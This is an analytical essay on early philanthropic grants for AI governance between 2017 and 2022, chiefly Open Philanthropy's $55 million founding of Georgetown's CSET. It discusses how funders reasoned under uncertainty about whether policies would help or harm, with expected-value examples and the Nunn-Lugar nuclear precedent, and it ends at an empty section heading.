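# Large early grants for AI policy, 2017 to 2022, and what they achieved

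## What funders were unsure of, and the grants they made anyway

Between 2017 and 2022, a handful of philanthropic funders paid for people and institutions to work on AI governance, the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Their main concern was transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. They made the grants even though they could not tell which policies would make such AI safer and which would make it more dangerous. The largest grant, $55 million from the American funder Open Philanthropy in January 2019, paid to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington.

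### The funders

Open Philanthropy supplied most of the money. It began as a project within the charity evaluator GiveWell and later became independent. Its main donors were Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Their foundation, Good Ventures, paid for grants that Open Philanthropy's staff investigated and recommended. In November 2025 the organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving. According to Coefficient Giving (2025), the new name reflects a move from working mainly with one philanthropic partner to advising many. By then the organisation had directed more than $4 billion since 2014.

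Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped to build Skype, gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which gathers applications and has a changing group of independent assessors recommend grants to donors. The fund's *SFF-2021-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) explains how the amounts were decided. Each assessor estimated how much good further money would do at each applicant, the donors stated how far they would defer to each assessor, and a program simulated many ways of dividing the money. The procedure favours projects that at least one assessor is excited about over projects that everybody likes. That suits a field where people disagree, because a grant can go ahead without consensus. But it protects less well against harmful grants. In that round, any assessor could veto the group's public endorsement of a grant, but the donor could still make it.

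The EA Infrastructure Fund worked on a smaller scale. It supports projects connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, and then do it. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) reports about $1.2 million in grants from one round, including $100,000 for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank concerned with extreme risks. The fund itself received money from the bigger donors. Open Philanthropy's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* reports giving it $500,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists another $699,000 from Tallinn. These funders were few and connected, so backing from two or three of them is weaker evidence of a grantee's merit than backing from as many unconnected donors.

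### Two questions nobody could answer

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance, described the difficulty in *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020). Funders can't directly bring about a good outcome from transformative AI, so they have to choose an intermediate goal, such as tighter regulation, and hope that achieving it will improve the outcome. Muehlhauser gave two examples of goals that might not improve it.

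Funders in 2020 did not know whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would reduce catastrophic risk. It might also raise the risk by favouring AI development in states with lower safety standards and less interest in cooperation. Nor did they know whether faster AI development would help. Faster economic growth could make politics less of a fight over fixed shares, but faster development could also leave too little time to develop and test the technical and political safeguards that transformative AI would need. The answers depended on facts funders did not have, such as how much ground developers elsewhere would gain if Western ones slowed down, and whether anyone would use extra time to work on safety.

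Muehlhauser calls this sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm overall. A funder facing it risks not only wasting money on a campaign that fails, but also paying for one that succeeds in passing a bad law and makes the world worse. In Muehlhauser's worked example, a one-in-five chance of serious harm halves the expected value of a grant, which can take it below the funding bar, the least expected benefit per dollar that a funder accepts. Muehlhauser had met the problem more often in AI governance than in some of Open Philanthropy's other areas, such as technical research on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that reliably do what their designers want.

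In 2021, Muehlhauser wrote in a personal capacity that his employer, Open Philanthropy, had struggled since about 2015 to find AI governance grants that promised enough benefit per dollar. He attributed this to three bottlenecks, which made grantmaking slower than he would have liked.

Open Philanthropy funded this work out of longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is morally very important. Muehlhauser guessed that a few thousand people in the world held that view as their main outlook, and that far fewer of them had the skills and experience for AI governance. Because of this shortage, most of his grants went to people who did not share the outlook and might never have heard of it.

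Outsiders of that kind could still do useful work if the funder knew what to ask of them, but Muehlhauser saw Open Philanthropy's lack of strategic clarity as another bottleneck. It did not know well enough which intermediate goals were worth pursuing to spend large sums on them. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field and reported "very little consensus" on which would do more good than harm. They did not even agree on whether faster or slower AI progress would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. He thought agreement might have shrunk over the preceding few years, perhaps because more people had joined the discussion. He did not treat consensus as a condition for spending, since a funder can be clear about its goals while experts disagree, but he took this disagreement as a sign that the questions were hard.

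The obvious remedy was to fund research into the goals, but this was limited by his last bottleneck. Such research was difficult to define and delegate to people who did not already think about the problem in longtermist terms, because a researcher's starting point affects how they approach the question. In a minority of cases, the findings might also be dangerous to spread. Clearer goals would have let Open Philanthropy hire from a much larger pool, but finding those goals required people who were already scarce.

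One reader disputed that the work had proved so hard, replying that hardly anyone had tried it. The reader saw little sign of basic steps such as listing plausible goals, planning for a range of scenarios or running tabletop exercises. If that was right, the lack of clarity was partly due to a lack of effort, which a funder can help to fix.

### Capacity instead of policies

Open Philanthropy was cautious mainly about particular policies, and was far more willing to fund the capacity to study policies and advise on them. In 2020 Muehlhauser named four kinds of work it supported: research into how AI might develop and which goals would help; research and advocacy for the few goals it had come to think beneficial; field-building, which means paying for people, institutions and networks; and training and advice for governments and companies. Those few goals were modest. Muehlhauser's example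 was greater awareness of how hard it is to be highly confident that an advanced AI system will behave safely. He had no concrete list of such goals, because his views of their likely effects were still changing.

His advice to individuals in 2021 followed similar reasoning. He thought the most consequential decisions about AI might fall within a fairly short period, which would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 if it came this century. Someone who spent the years before then building skill and credibility in government could act once the right course became clearer. Funding a think tank or a fellowship programme applies the same reasoning to a group, since the funder pays now so that people can act later and puts off choosing a policy.

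Alexander Berger, who is the organisation's chief executive, and Oehlsen gave the same explanation in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025). They wrote that, because of the uncertainty, the organisation had backed academic research, institutions that could investigate policy responses, and programmes to train people. It gave grantees considerable freedom, and so it ended up funding many who disagreed with one another about both the risks and the remedies. They regarded that as an advantage. This is a reasonable defence for a funder that does not know who is right, but the same freedom leaves the funder little say in which of its grantees prevails.

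In 2020, Muehlhauser offered a precedent from nuclear policy. As the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Carnegie's president arranged a meeting where Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar learned of one of its reports, by Ash Carter and others. The senators then introduced the law that funded the dismantling of Soviet weapons, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. The foundations had funded the expertise, and legislators and their staff turned it into policy with Carter's help. Muehlhauser used the story only to show that governing a technology can have a very large effect. It is a single case, picked because it succeeded, so it doesn't show how many similar reports had no effect. Open Philanthropy accepted the risk of funding work that had no effect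 as part of what it calls hits-based giving, in which most grants may achieve little but a few may achieve a great deal.

### The grants

An early bet here means a grant made before 2023 to build AI policy capacity, before its funder had a clear strategy. The first ones went mostly to universities. UCLA's law school received about $1.5 million in 2017, according to Open Philanthropy's *UCLA School of Law — AI Governance*. Good Ventures' *Yale University — Research on the Global Politics of AI* reports that the political scientist Allan Dafoe received about $300,000 the same year for research he continued at Oxford, where the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) developed. The 2017 grant to OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, was much larger. Open Philanthropy (2017) attributed the grant's unusual structure to a partnership in which Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky,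 joined OpenAI's board.

CSET followed in 2019 with a five-year founding grant from Open Philanthropy (*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*). The funder added to it twice in 2021, the second time with $38.9 million in general support, which a grantee may spend as it sees fit (Good Ventures, *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)*). In Britain, Tallinn supported CLTR in three successive SFF rounds, the last of which is listed in Survival and Flourishing Fund (2022). CLTR appears in SFF's lists as Alpenglow, its earlier name according to EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*.

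| Date | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | OpenAI | $30,000,000 over three years | General support, with a board seat | Open Philanthropy |
| May 2017 | Open Philanthropy | UCLA School of Law | $1,536,222 | Fellowship, research and meetings on AI governance | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Yale University | $299,320 | Dafoe's research on the global politics of AI | Good Ventures |
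| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | University of Oxford | £323,646 (about $429,770) | Continuation of Dafoe's research | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy | Georgetown University | $55,000,000 over five years | Founding of CSET | Open Philanthropy |
| 2020 | Open Philanthropy | GovAI | $450,000 | General support, intended for visiting researchers | Open Philanthropy |
| June 2020 | Open Philanthropy | Wilson Center | $496,540 | AI policy seminars | Good Ventures |
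| January 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $8,000,000 | General support | Open Philanthropy |
| April 2021 | EA Infrastructure Fund | CLTR | $100,000 | Britain's resilience to catastrophic risks | EA Funds |
| First half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | CLTR | $1,013,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| August 2021 | Open Philanthropy | CSET | $38,920,000 over three years | General support | Good Ventures |
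| Second half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | CLTR | $885,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Second half of 2021 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | GovAI | $591,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| January 2022 | Open Philanthropy | Technology Policy Fellowship | $2,869,940 | Fellows in AI and biosecurity policy, 2022 cohort | Open Philanthropy |
| First half of 2022 | Jaan Tallinn, through SFF | CLTR | $908,000 | General support | Survival and Flourishing Fund |

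These fifteen grants come to about $141 million. CSET's three account for $101.9 million and OpenAI's for $30 million, which leaves $9.6 million for the other eleven, so judging the early grants by their total mostly means judging CSET. The total overstates the money for AI policy in one way, since CLTR and the fellowship also work on biosecurity, and Muehlhauser guessed that between 35% and 90% of the OpenAI grant had supported governance. But it also omits many smaller grants. By late 2020 Open Philanthropy alone had made 37 grants with some governance purpose. Among other donors, Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* reports $2 million in November 2019 for CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, and EA Forum mentions more than £1 million for CLTR from a private foundation. CSET put Open Philanthropy's 2021 increase at $42 million, about $3 million more than the August grant, and its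 own total funds for 2019 to 2025 at over $100 million.

CSET was an exception to the pattern that Muehlhauser described, and the bottlenecks he identified help explain why. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and Open Philanthropy believed that he also broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. The field was short of such people. His staff could also advise officials on AI and security without being longtermists and before anyone had settled which policies were best. Even with the CSET grant, Open Philanthropy gave less each year for work on AI risk than for global health or scientific research.

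Grants committed from 2023 onwards cannot explain what grantees had achieved before then. They also came after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, when governments were giving AI far more attention. In August 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience — General Support*, CLTR received £4 million over three years and an offer to match up to £3 million more from other donors. Open Philanthropy reports that GovAI received about $3 million in general support in February 2025, and Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* lists another $2.8 million. Earlier grants could still fund work in these years. CSET's August 2021 grant, for example, was to last three years, so it was still paying for work in 2024.

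Even when Open Philanthropy paid for policy capacity, it could not be sure whether the effect would be good or bad. When it founded CSET, it worried that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could be premature and harmful, and that a think tank on AI and security might hasten it by drawing attention to the subject. It relied on CSET's staff to share its caution. A funder that pays for advisers can leave the choice of policy open, but the advisers will eventually recommend something, and the effects of that recommendation may be impossible to foresee.

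## Deciding on a grant that might do harm

A funder has to decide whether to pay grantees even when it cannot foresee what they will recommend. Open Philanthropy thought in terms of expected value, which means weighting each possible outcome by its probability, adding up the results and comparing the total with the cost. Its staff could seldom put reliable numbers on a policy grant, but even invented numbers show how much a chance of harm matters and why paying for expertise can be better than paying for a campaign.

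### How a chance of harm changes the sum

In his 2020 account of Open Philanthropy's grants, Muehlhauser imagined a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit and a 60% chance of doing almost nothing. Its expected value is 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, or $25,000 per expected unit. He then supposed that the grant also had a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, which left a 40% chance of no effect. The expected value falls to (0.4 × 100) − (0.2 × 100) = 20 units, and the cost doubles to $50,000 per expected unit, even though the grant is twice as likely to do good as harm.

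Whether the grant remains worth making depends on the funding bar. Suppose the funder will pay at most $40,000 a unit. A $1 million grant must then promise at least 25 units. If the chance of benefit stays at 40% and *h* is the chance of harm, the condition is 40 − 100*h* ≥ 25, so *h* may not exceed 15%. (The $40,000 is only an illustration. In 2020 Open Philanthropy was still working out what threshold to use for its longtermist grants.)

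The size of the harm matters as much as its probability. If the bad outcome did 300 units of harm instead of 100, the same bar would allow at most a 5% chance of it, and if it did 1,500 units, at most 1%. Nobody can estimate to within a few percentage points how likely a think tank is to make the world worse, yet in Muehlhauser's example the funder would make the grant at an estimate of 10% and refuse it at 20%.

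### Hits and disasters

A funder that practises hits-based giving accepts a high risk that a grant will achieve nothing, which is different from accepting a risk that it will do harm. Karnofsky explained the approach in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy. He regarded a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 premature deaths as no better than one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. Open Philanthropy was therefore willing to back work that was more than 90% likely to fail. Karnofsky thought philanthropists were especially suited to such bets because they don't need to make a profit or justify their work to a wide audience. He concluded that a funder looking for hits should not insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, should not avoid controversy, and should give good leaders money with few conditions where possible.

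In Karnofsky's example, the worst result is that the money achieves nothing. If the second grant also had a 10% chance of causing 5,000 deaths, its expected value would be zero. Karnofsky told grantmakers to consider the worst plausible case as well as the best, and to let the worst case determine how cautiously they proceeded. But his historical examples don't help them do this. They include the research behind the Green Revolution in agriculture, the contraceptive pill and the American conservative legal movement, and he noted that he had picked them for the size of their effects, whether or not those effects were good. He also acknowledged that successes are easier to remember than failures, but argued that these donors would have been on a fairly short list of prominent funders in their fields even before they succeeded, so he hadn't picked them from a huge number of candidates.

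Coefficient Giving's later statement of the approach, *Hits-Based Giving*, is more guarded. Staff suspect that their estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic. Because failed bets can also have real downsides, they see uncertainty as a practical reason to favour safer grants, and they look for projects whose worst case is acceptable. The successes they describe are in protein design, housing reform and farm animal welfare, where results are easier to count than in AI policy.

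Harm, like benefit, may also be concentrated in a few projects. Effective altruists expect the best projects to do vastly more good than typical ones, and Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the same reasoning suggests the worst do vastly more harm. One of their arguments is that someone who takes on an important goal may crowd out a more competent person, and if the goal then goes unmet, the loss is as large as the success would have been. A class of grants can therefore do harm overall even if nearly every grant in it does good. For example, if nineteen grants each do 10 units of good and a twentieth does 200 units of harm, the net result is 10 units of harm. Their argument doesn't establish how common such disasters are, but it does mean that a funder can't judge a class of grants by its best example.

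### When the probabilities are in doubt

To do these sums, the funder has to put a probability on harm. The philosopher Hilary Greaves explains in *Cluelessness* why that may be difficult. She distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about distant consequences. With the first kind, the possibilities cancel out. Helping an old lady across the road might, through a long chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a dictator in the next century, but it is equally plausible that not helping her would. The helper can therefore ignore both possibilities.

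Greaves calls the harder kind complex cluelessness. It arises when there are some reasons to think that one option will tend to have better long-run effects, some reasons to favor the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is distributing bednets against malaria, which affects the size of the population, and there are reasonable arguments on both sides about whether that is good. These arguments don't cancel out, because those on each side are of different kinds. No sensible principle justifies assuming even odds merely because the arguments are inconclusive.

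Strict AI rules might make developers more careful, but they might also move development to less careful countries. The arguments for these two effects are not symmetrical, so a funder who puts the odds of harm at 50% is making a judgement about regulation that could be wrong.

More thought may not settle the matter either. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, describes what he calls a deliberation ladder, a series of arguments in which each overturns the conclusion of the one before. His example is whether to fund nanotechnology:

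- Its uses in medicine and energy are a reason to fund it, but it could also produce terrible weapons, which is a reason not to.
- If someone will develop it anyway, it may be better for responsible people to get there first. But if they are already ahead, more money only shortens the time to prepare.
- If nobody will prepare seriously until a large project is under way, it is better to start that project early. But if superintelligent AI could remove the dangers of nanotechnology, it is better for the AI to come first.

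Bostrom saw no reason to think the ladder ended there. Arguments over whether to speed up or slow down AI have the same form, and a funder who stops at any step will be too sure of the answer.

A funder unsure of the probabilities can settle on the best estimates available and calculate the expected value anyway. Greaves concedes that this may be right, but she also explores keeping a range of probabilities instead. Suppose a policy would be worth either +100 or −100 units, and the evidence supports any probability from 30% to 70% that it is good. The expected value of a successful campaign for it then ranges from −40 to +40 units. Under a permissive rule, which forbids an option only if some alternative does better at every probability in the range, the funder may either pay for the campaign or decline. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, finds that such a rule is hard to reconcile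 with many of the priority rankings that effective altruists have proposed.

Other philosophers are less pessimistic. Burch-Brown (2014) argues in *Clues for Consequentialists* that certain patterns of action tend to have better consequences, even when nobody can trace the results of a single act. A funder might therefore have good reason to support informed decision-making in general, even with no idea whether a particular law would help. According to Friederich, Greaves herself suggests choosing projects that aim at the long term from the start. That can't be enough for AI governance, since Open Philanthropy's grants had that aim and it was still uncertain whether they would do more good than harm.

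### Paying to find out first

Muehlhauser's preference for capacity makes sense if people can learn something before they have to act. If the same policy is worth +100 or −100 units and the odds really are even, a campaign that gets it adopted now has an expected value of zero. Suppose instead that the funder pays for a body that studies the question, reaches the right answer 75% of the time, and promotes the policy only if its findings are favourable.

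There is a 37.5% chance that the policy is good and the body backs it, which adds 37.5 units to the expected value, and a 12.5% chance that the policy is bad and the body backs it, which subtracts 12.5. Otherwise the body does nothing, so the expected value is 25 units. Economists call this option value because it comes from being able to decline. If the body costs $1 million, it only just meets the bar of $40,000 a unit.

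The benefit depends on how often the body's findings are right and on whether it refrains from promoting the policy when they are unfavourable. A body that is right 60% of the time is worth 10 units, and one that is right half the time is worth zero because it has learned nothing. A body that promotes the policy whatever it finds is also worth zero, however good its research, because it has become an ordinary campaign. If a body promotes the policy in half of the cases where its findings are unfavourable, its value falls from 25 units to 12.5.

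The argument also holds if the odds are somewhat uncertain. If the policy has only a 30% chance of being good, the body is worth 5 units and the campaign −40. If the chance is 70%, the body is worth 45 and the campaign 40. Across this whole range, the body is better than both the campaign and doing nothing, so the permissive rule, which did not settle whether to fund the campaign, supports funding the body. But the money has other uses, and at the 30% end a $1 million body would cost $200,000 per expected unit, far above the bar.

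The body's value also depends on whether it has an answer in time. If there is a 40% chance that governments decide before then, and the body then has no influence, its value falls from 25 units to 15. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky estimated in 2016 that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI within 20 years. He also thought that fields and institutions grow slowly and that philanthropists are well placed to give them steady, long-term support. These points favour starting early.

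### What the preferred grants assumed

The four kinds of work that Open Philanthropy favoured in 2020 rest on different assumptions.

| Kind of work | Examples | What must be true for it to help |
|---|---|---|
| Research into how AI may develop and which goals to pursue | GovAI | Researchers can find answers in time, and people with influence accept them |
| Research and advocacy for goals already judged beneficial | Work on how to gain high assurance in advanced AI systems | The funder is right about the goal |
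| Field-building | Scholarships and career advice | The people it supports gain influence and use it well |
| Training and advice for governments and companies | CSET, the Wilson Center | Better-informed decision-makers make safer decisions |

Only advocacy requires the funder to know, when it makes the grant, which goals are good. With the other kinds of work, the funder can leave that judgement to someone else or until later. Open Philanthropy limited the risk of funding advocacy by choosing goals that few people would expect to do harm.

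Research comes closest to the body in the example, and its record up to 2021 was discouraging. Replying to the reader who thought hardly anyone had tried to identify good intermediate goals, Muehlhauser said there had been a fair amount of unpublished work, but that it had usually failed to convince anyone not already sympathetic to its conclusions. A correct answer that persuades nobody is no more useful than a coin toss, so the 75% in the example has to cover both finding the answer and getting people to accept it.

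Advice to governments can be useful without an agreed answer, but only if officials use it well. Muehlhauser reported that people in the field disagreed even about whether to make governments generally better informed about AI. Some of those who objected thought it would make little difference, not that it would do harm. That objection is much less serious for a funder, because a grant that does nothing wastes only money.

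By 2025 Open Philanthropy was willing to go further. Its *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* invites proposals for developing policies, including policies for leading AI companies and for international governance, alongside its programmes to train people. Open Philanthropy may have done this because it had waited and learned, or because it was still unsure but saw that governments were about to act with or without its advice.

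### How capacity can do harm

The case for funding capacity is weakest where it assumes that the funded institute will show restraint. An institute needs publications, an audience and further grants, which are hard to win by repeatedly advising officials to wait. Its staff also have their own views and build reputations on them, so once they have publicly recommended a policy, they have a reason to keep defending it. CSET, for example, was founded to inform policy but ended up influencing a particular one, the American export controls on chips, whose value is still disputed.

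A funder can try to guard against harm by choosing leaders who share its caution, or by supporting several institutions that disagree with each other. Open Philanthropy did both, but most of the money in its early AI policy grants went to CSET. Grantees with different opinions offer little protection if officials mostly hear from the largest one.

Even an institute that recommends nothing may draw attention to its subject. Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that it would be "easy to do harm while trying to do good" in this field. He worried that efforts to publicise the risks of AI could lead to crude or inaccurate press coverage, which could make premature or counterproductive regulation more likely. He thought they had already contributed to such coverage to some degree. Open Philanthropy had the same worry about CSET. Karnofsky's answer was to watch for the danger and work closely with technical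 experts. Another reply, easier to make after ChatGPT, is that politicians were going to notice AI anyway, and it was better for them to have informed advisers when they did. This is persuasive for 2023 but less so for 2019, when a new institute could still affect how soon officials took an interest and whether they thought of AI mainly as a matter of national security.

Trained people may also speed up a race to deploy powerful AI, and Karnofsky feared that institutions in such a race would neglect precautions. People who learn about AI in order to make it safer can use the same knowledge to build it or to urge their government to get ahead. One reader made a similar point in an online discussion of Kokotajlo and Oprea's paper, remarking that the leading AI laboratories had all grown out of concern about AI safety. Another replied that the laboratories' staff might otherwise have worked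 at Google or Meta, in what the reader considered a much weaker safety culture. The two disagreed about counterfactual impact, which depends on what would have happened otherwise, and nobody can observe that.

Even with these objections, funding capacity is less risky than funding a campaign for a policy of unknown value. But a funder has to subtract something for side effects. In the example above, side effects that did 25 units of harm would cancel the whole benefit of the research, even if the body never knowingly backed a bad policy.

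### The Nunn-Lugar precedent

Muehlhauser opens his account of AI governance grants with the dismantling of Soviet nuclear weapons, which is a good test of how much a funder can claim for the capacity it funds. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2012), which helped pay for the report by Carter and his colleagues, says the report "in turn led to" the Nunn-Lugar Act. Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, a case study on Open Philanthropy's website, gives the foundations a substantial but smaller role.

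The best evidence for their influence is that a similar proposal had just failed. In autumn 1991, Senator Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed spending defence money on securing Soviet weapons and on humanitarian aid. They met strong opposition and withdrew the plan in mid-November. Six days later, Carter presented the report's findings to Nunn and Lugar, and two days after that he gave the same briefing to 16 senators. By the end of the month, the Senate had voted 86 to 8 for a new $500 million version. Several senators who had opposed the first plan changed their minds, and Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen opinion in the Senate shift so abruptly.

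Soskis likens the failed plan to the control in an experiment, but other things changed besides the briefing. Lugar's support made the effort bipartisan, and its backers now presented it as a matter of American security rather than foreign aid. Soviet officials and analysts had come to Washington that autumn to ask for help with storing and dismantling the weapons, and Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law. Nunn had been worried since visiting Moscow in August. When Carter arrived to brief the two senators, their staff were already working on a similar scheme.

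Soskis concludes that Congress might have passed something similar without the foundations, but almost certainly not as fast. The speed could still have mattered a great deal, because the Soviet Union was about to break up and each month of delay left weapons less secure. But saying that the grants sped up the programme is a smaller claim than crediting them with every warhead it dismantled. Soskis had also not established whether the researchers could have done some of the work with only their universities' money.

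The speed depended on much older grants. Carnegie began a programme on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, and the MacArthur Foundation gave the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, $5 million in 1989 for work that included much of the relevant policy research. Carter and William Perry, a Stanford professor who worked with him, had often met both senators at events that Carnegie sponsored. Both men later ran the government programme, Perry as secretary of defense and Carter as an assistant secretary. Carnegie's support had also led to the founding of Harvard's Russian Research Center in 1948. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2005) describes the result as a store of knowledge that senior policymakers could draw on as the Cold War began. In both cases Carnegie paid for expertise years before officials used it, as Open Philanthropy hoped to do for AI.

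The comparison is weaker on the question of harm, because funders of AI policy had no agreed goal. In 1991, the researchers, the senators and the Soviet visitors all wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of the wrong hands, and most of the opposition was to sending aid to a rival. The supporters lacked a detailed plan and enough votes, and the foundations' grantees helped with both. These grantees were trusted experts with a report ready and access to two senators, and they got a good law passed sooner. Experts in that position could also have sped up the passage of a bad law.

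## Designing a founding grant: Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Open Philanthropy wanted officials to have the kind of help with AI that Carter had given the two senators with nuclear weapons, but few people in Washington could provide it. The $55 million with which it founded CSET in January 2019, about $11 million a year for five years, was the largest grant it had made, according to Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Helen Toner on the new 30-person research group in DC*, an interview with one of CSET's founding staff. (Some secondary pages put the founding grant at $15 million, which is wrong.)

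### Why officials needed advice

Open Philanthropy expected governments to face more frequent demands to act on AI as research advanced. A large spending decision or a new regulation could then do a lot of good or harm, depending on details that nobody could foresee in 2019. Open Philanthropy wanted the people making those decisions to have good advice.

It also agreed with *Technology Roulette*, a report by Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the navy, about what officials were getting wrong. Open Philanthropy had paid for outreach about the report. *Technology Roulette* argues that people in national security and foreign policy often concentrate too much on technological superiority, which is not the same as security. Having the best technology does not prevent accidents with it or what Danzig calls emergent effects, which appear in a whole system although no single part shows them. His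 example is the First World War, which he regards as an emergent consequence of the way countries adapted to new technology.

Open Philanthropy thought that the most important risks from advanced AI included arms races and crises in which a state strikes first because it fears losing its weapons if it waits. A single-minded pursuit of superiority could make such risks much worse. By this reasoning, it would not be enough for CSET to teach officials more about AI or China's progress in it. Officials would also have to worry more about accidents and races.

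### The choices in the design

Open Philanthropy could have funded an established think tank, but a new organization could hire specifically for detailed questions about AI and national security. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy before becoming CSET's first director of strategy, told Wiblin and Harris that the founders thought too little work was going into those questions. The founding team included a former CIA analyst of Chinese science and technology, a former Pentagon planner of cyber operations and a data scientist who had worked at the Department of Homeland Security. The idea seemed odd enough at the time that people asked whether a "whole organization" on the subject meant about four people, Toner recalled in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025).

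As a new institute, CSET had no reputation of its own, so it relied on those of its host and its founder. Georgetown's School of Foreign Service, the oldest school of international affairs in the United States, gave it a respected name and access to students. More than 70 students had worked on CSET's reports within about three years, according to The Hoya's *CSET Receives 42 Million Grant, Set to Self Fund Through 2025*. CSET also came under the university's conflict-of-interest rules. But it had to raise its money outside the university, so Georgetown offered little protection if donors lost interest.

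Matheny, the former head of the intelligence community's research agency, also sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress had created in 2018. Open Philanthropy checked his standing in confidential conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking. It believed that he combined this background with concern for the risks of new technology to a unique degree. Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, theorises that CSET exists only because of Matheny, since its funders had paid no attention to the security risks of China's progress in AI until somebody they trusted persuaded them. This is a guess, but it is consistent with how much weight Open Philanthropy put on Matheny.

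Presenting AI as a national security issue gave CSET access to the officials Danzig had criticised. It also meant answering their questions, which were often about how to stay ahead of China. In June 2019 Toner testified before a commission Congress had set up to examine the risks of America's dealings with China. She told Wiblin and Harris that she mainly wanted to stop the commissioners from thinking of AI as a device they could lock up inside the country's borders. She made the kind of correction Open Philanthropy had hoped for, arguing that AI was a very general technology and that researchers shared almost all their advances openly.

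The security framing can also encourage a focus on U.S. superiority. CSET called its first spring symposium, in April 2025, *How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition*, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). A title is weak evidence of what an institute believes, and CSET has also published introductions to AI safety and a brief on the rising cost of AI malfunctions. But the title is a reminder that an institute has to interest security officials before they will listen, and that they are interested in superiority.

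Open Philanthropy paid for five years at once partly because a new centre needs a long commitment to get started. Dewey Murdick, the data scientist on the founding team and later CSET's director, said in CSET's announcement of further funding that long-term funding let researchers choose the most important topics without being tied to short-term deliverables. A long commitment also gives the funder less control. If CSET had turned out to be mediocre after two years, Open Philanthropy would already have promised much of the money.

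The last choice was to offer advice and leave advocacy to others. CSET's *Funding Policy* states that the centre does not advocate for policies or lobby for specific actions, although its publications may include a researcher's view of which actions would improve security. In practice, advice and advocacy are hard to separate. Toner told ChinaTalk that CSET had sought out policymakers from the beginning, briefed them and worked with their teams on legislation. When the Biden administration was considering controls on American investment abroad, CSET's staff asked officials how they would implement the controls and whether they had the information to do it well. Officials can use that kind of help whatever policy they are considering. A 2025 article in *The Hill*, quoted in CSET's annual report, is harder to describe as neutral. In it, three CSET analysts warned that a congressional ban on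 state AI regulation would stifle innovation and endanger national security.

### What became of the four risks

Open Philanthropy published four reservations along with the grant. CSET's staff reviewed the text before publication, so it probably leaves out the funder's least flattering doubts. Still, each reservation is specific enough to follow up.

One concern was that the grant might be premature, because people understood advanced AI too poorly to give officials useful advice about it. CSET dealt with this mainly by choosing questions it could answer with data, such as what AI systems the Chinese military was buying. This produced plenty of advice, but less of it concerned the transformative AI that had drawn Open Philanthropy to the subject. Toner said in 2025 that most of her colleagues did not come from the part of the field that expects human-level AI soon. CSET had worked on how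 AI systems improve with scale and on testing them for weaknesses, but it had not published forecasts of radical change within a few years. She thought the gap between the systems people could test and the ones they feared had narrowed in the previous two years, which finally made the subject suitable for CSET's methods.

CSET has since moved closer to its funder's original concern, though this took more than six years. In the summer of 2025 it held a closed workshop on the automation of AI research, and its plans for 2026 included more work on the security and governance of the most advanced systems. The grant may have been too early to produce advice about those systems, but because of it an experienced institute already existed when they became easier to study, which is what an early grant is meant to achieve.

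Open Philanthropy had also worried about hastening premature regulation and, more broadly, about heavy government involvement. The best-known policy to which CSET contributed, the export controls on chips, restricted trade in hardware and did not set rules for AI systems, but it was still heavy government involvement. By the time CSET's analysts were defending the states' power to regulate AI in 2025, the fear of premature regulation was much weaker, since Open Philanthropy was by then inviting proposals to develop policies of its own.

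Despite the usual difficulties of a new organisation, CSET had more than 50 full-time staff within about three years and had produced more than 120 reports, by its own count. Its later difficulty was that others copied it. The founders had hoped to show other think tanks a different way to work, and Toner pointed out that RAND now has a huge programme on technology and national security, and that the Center for Strategic and International Studies does more translation and data analysis than it used to. This is a success for the field, but it lowers the return on another dollar for CSET, because a donor who wants this kind of research can now fund it elsewhere.

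### Losing the founder

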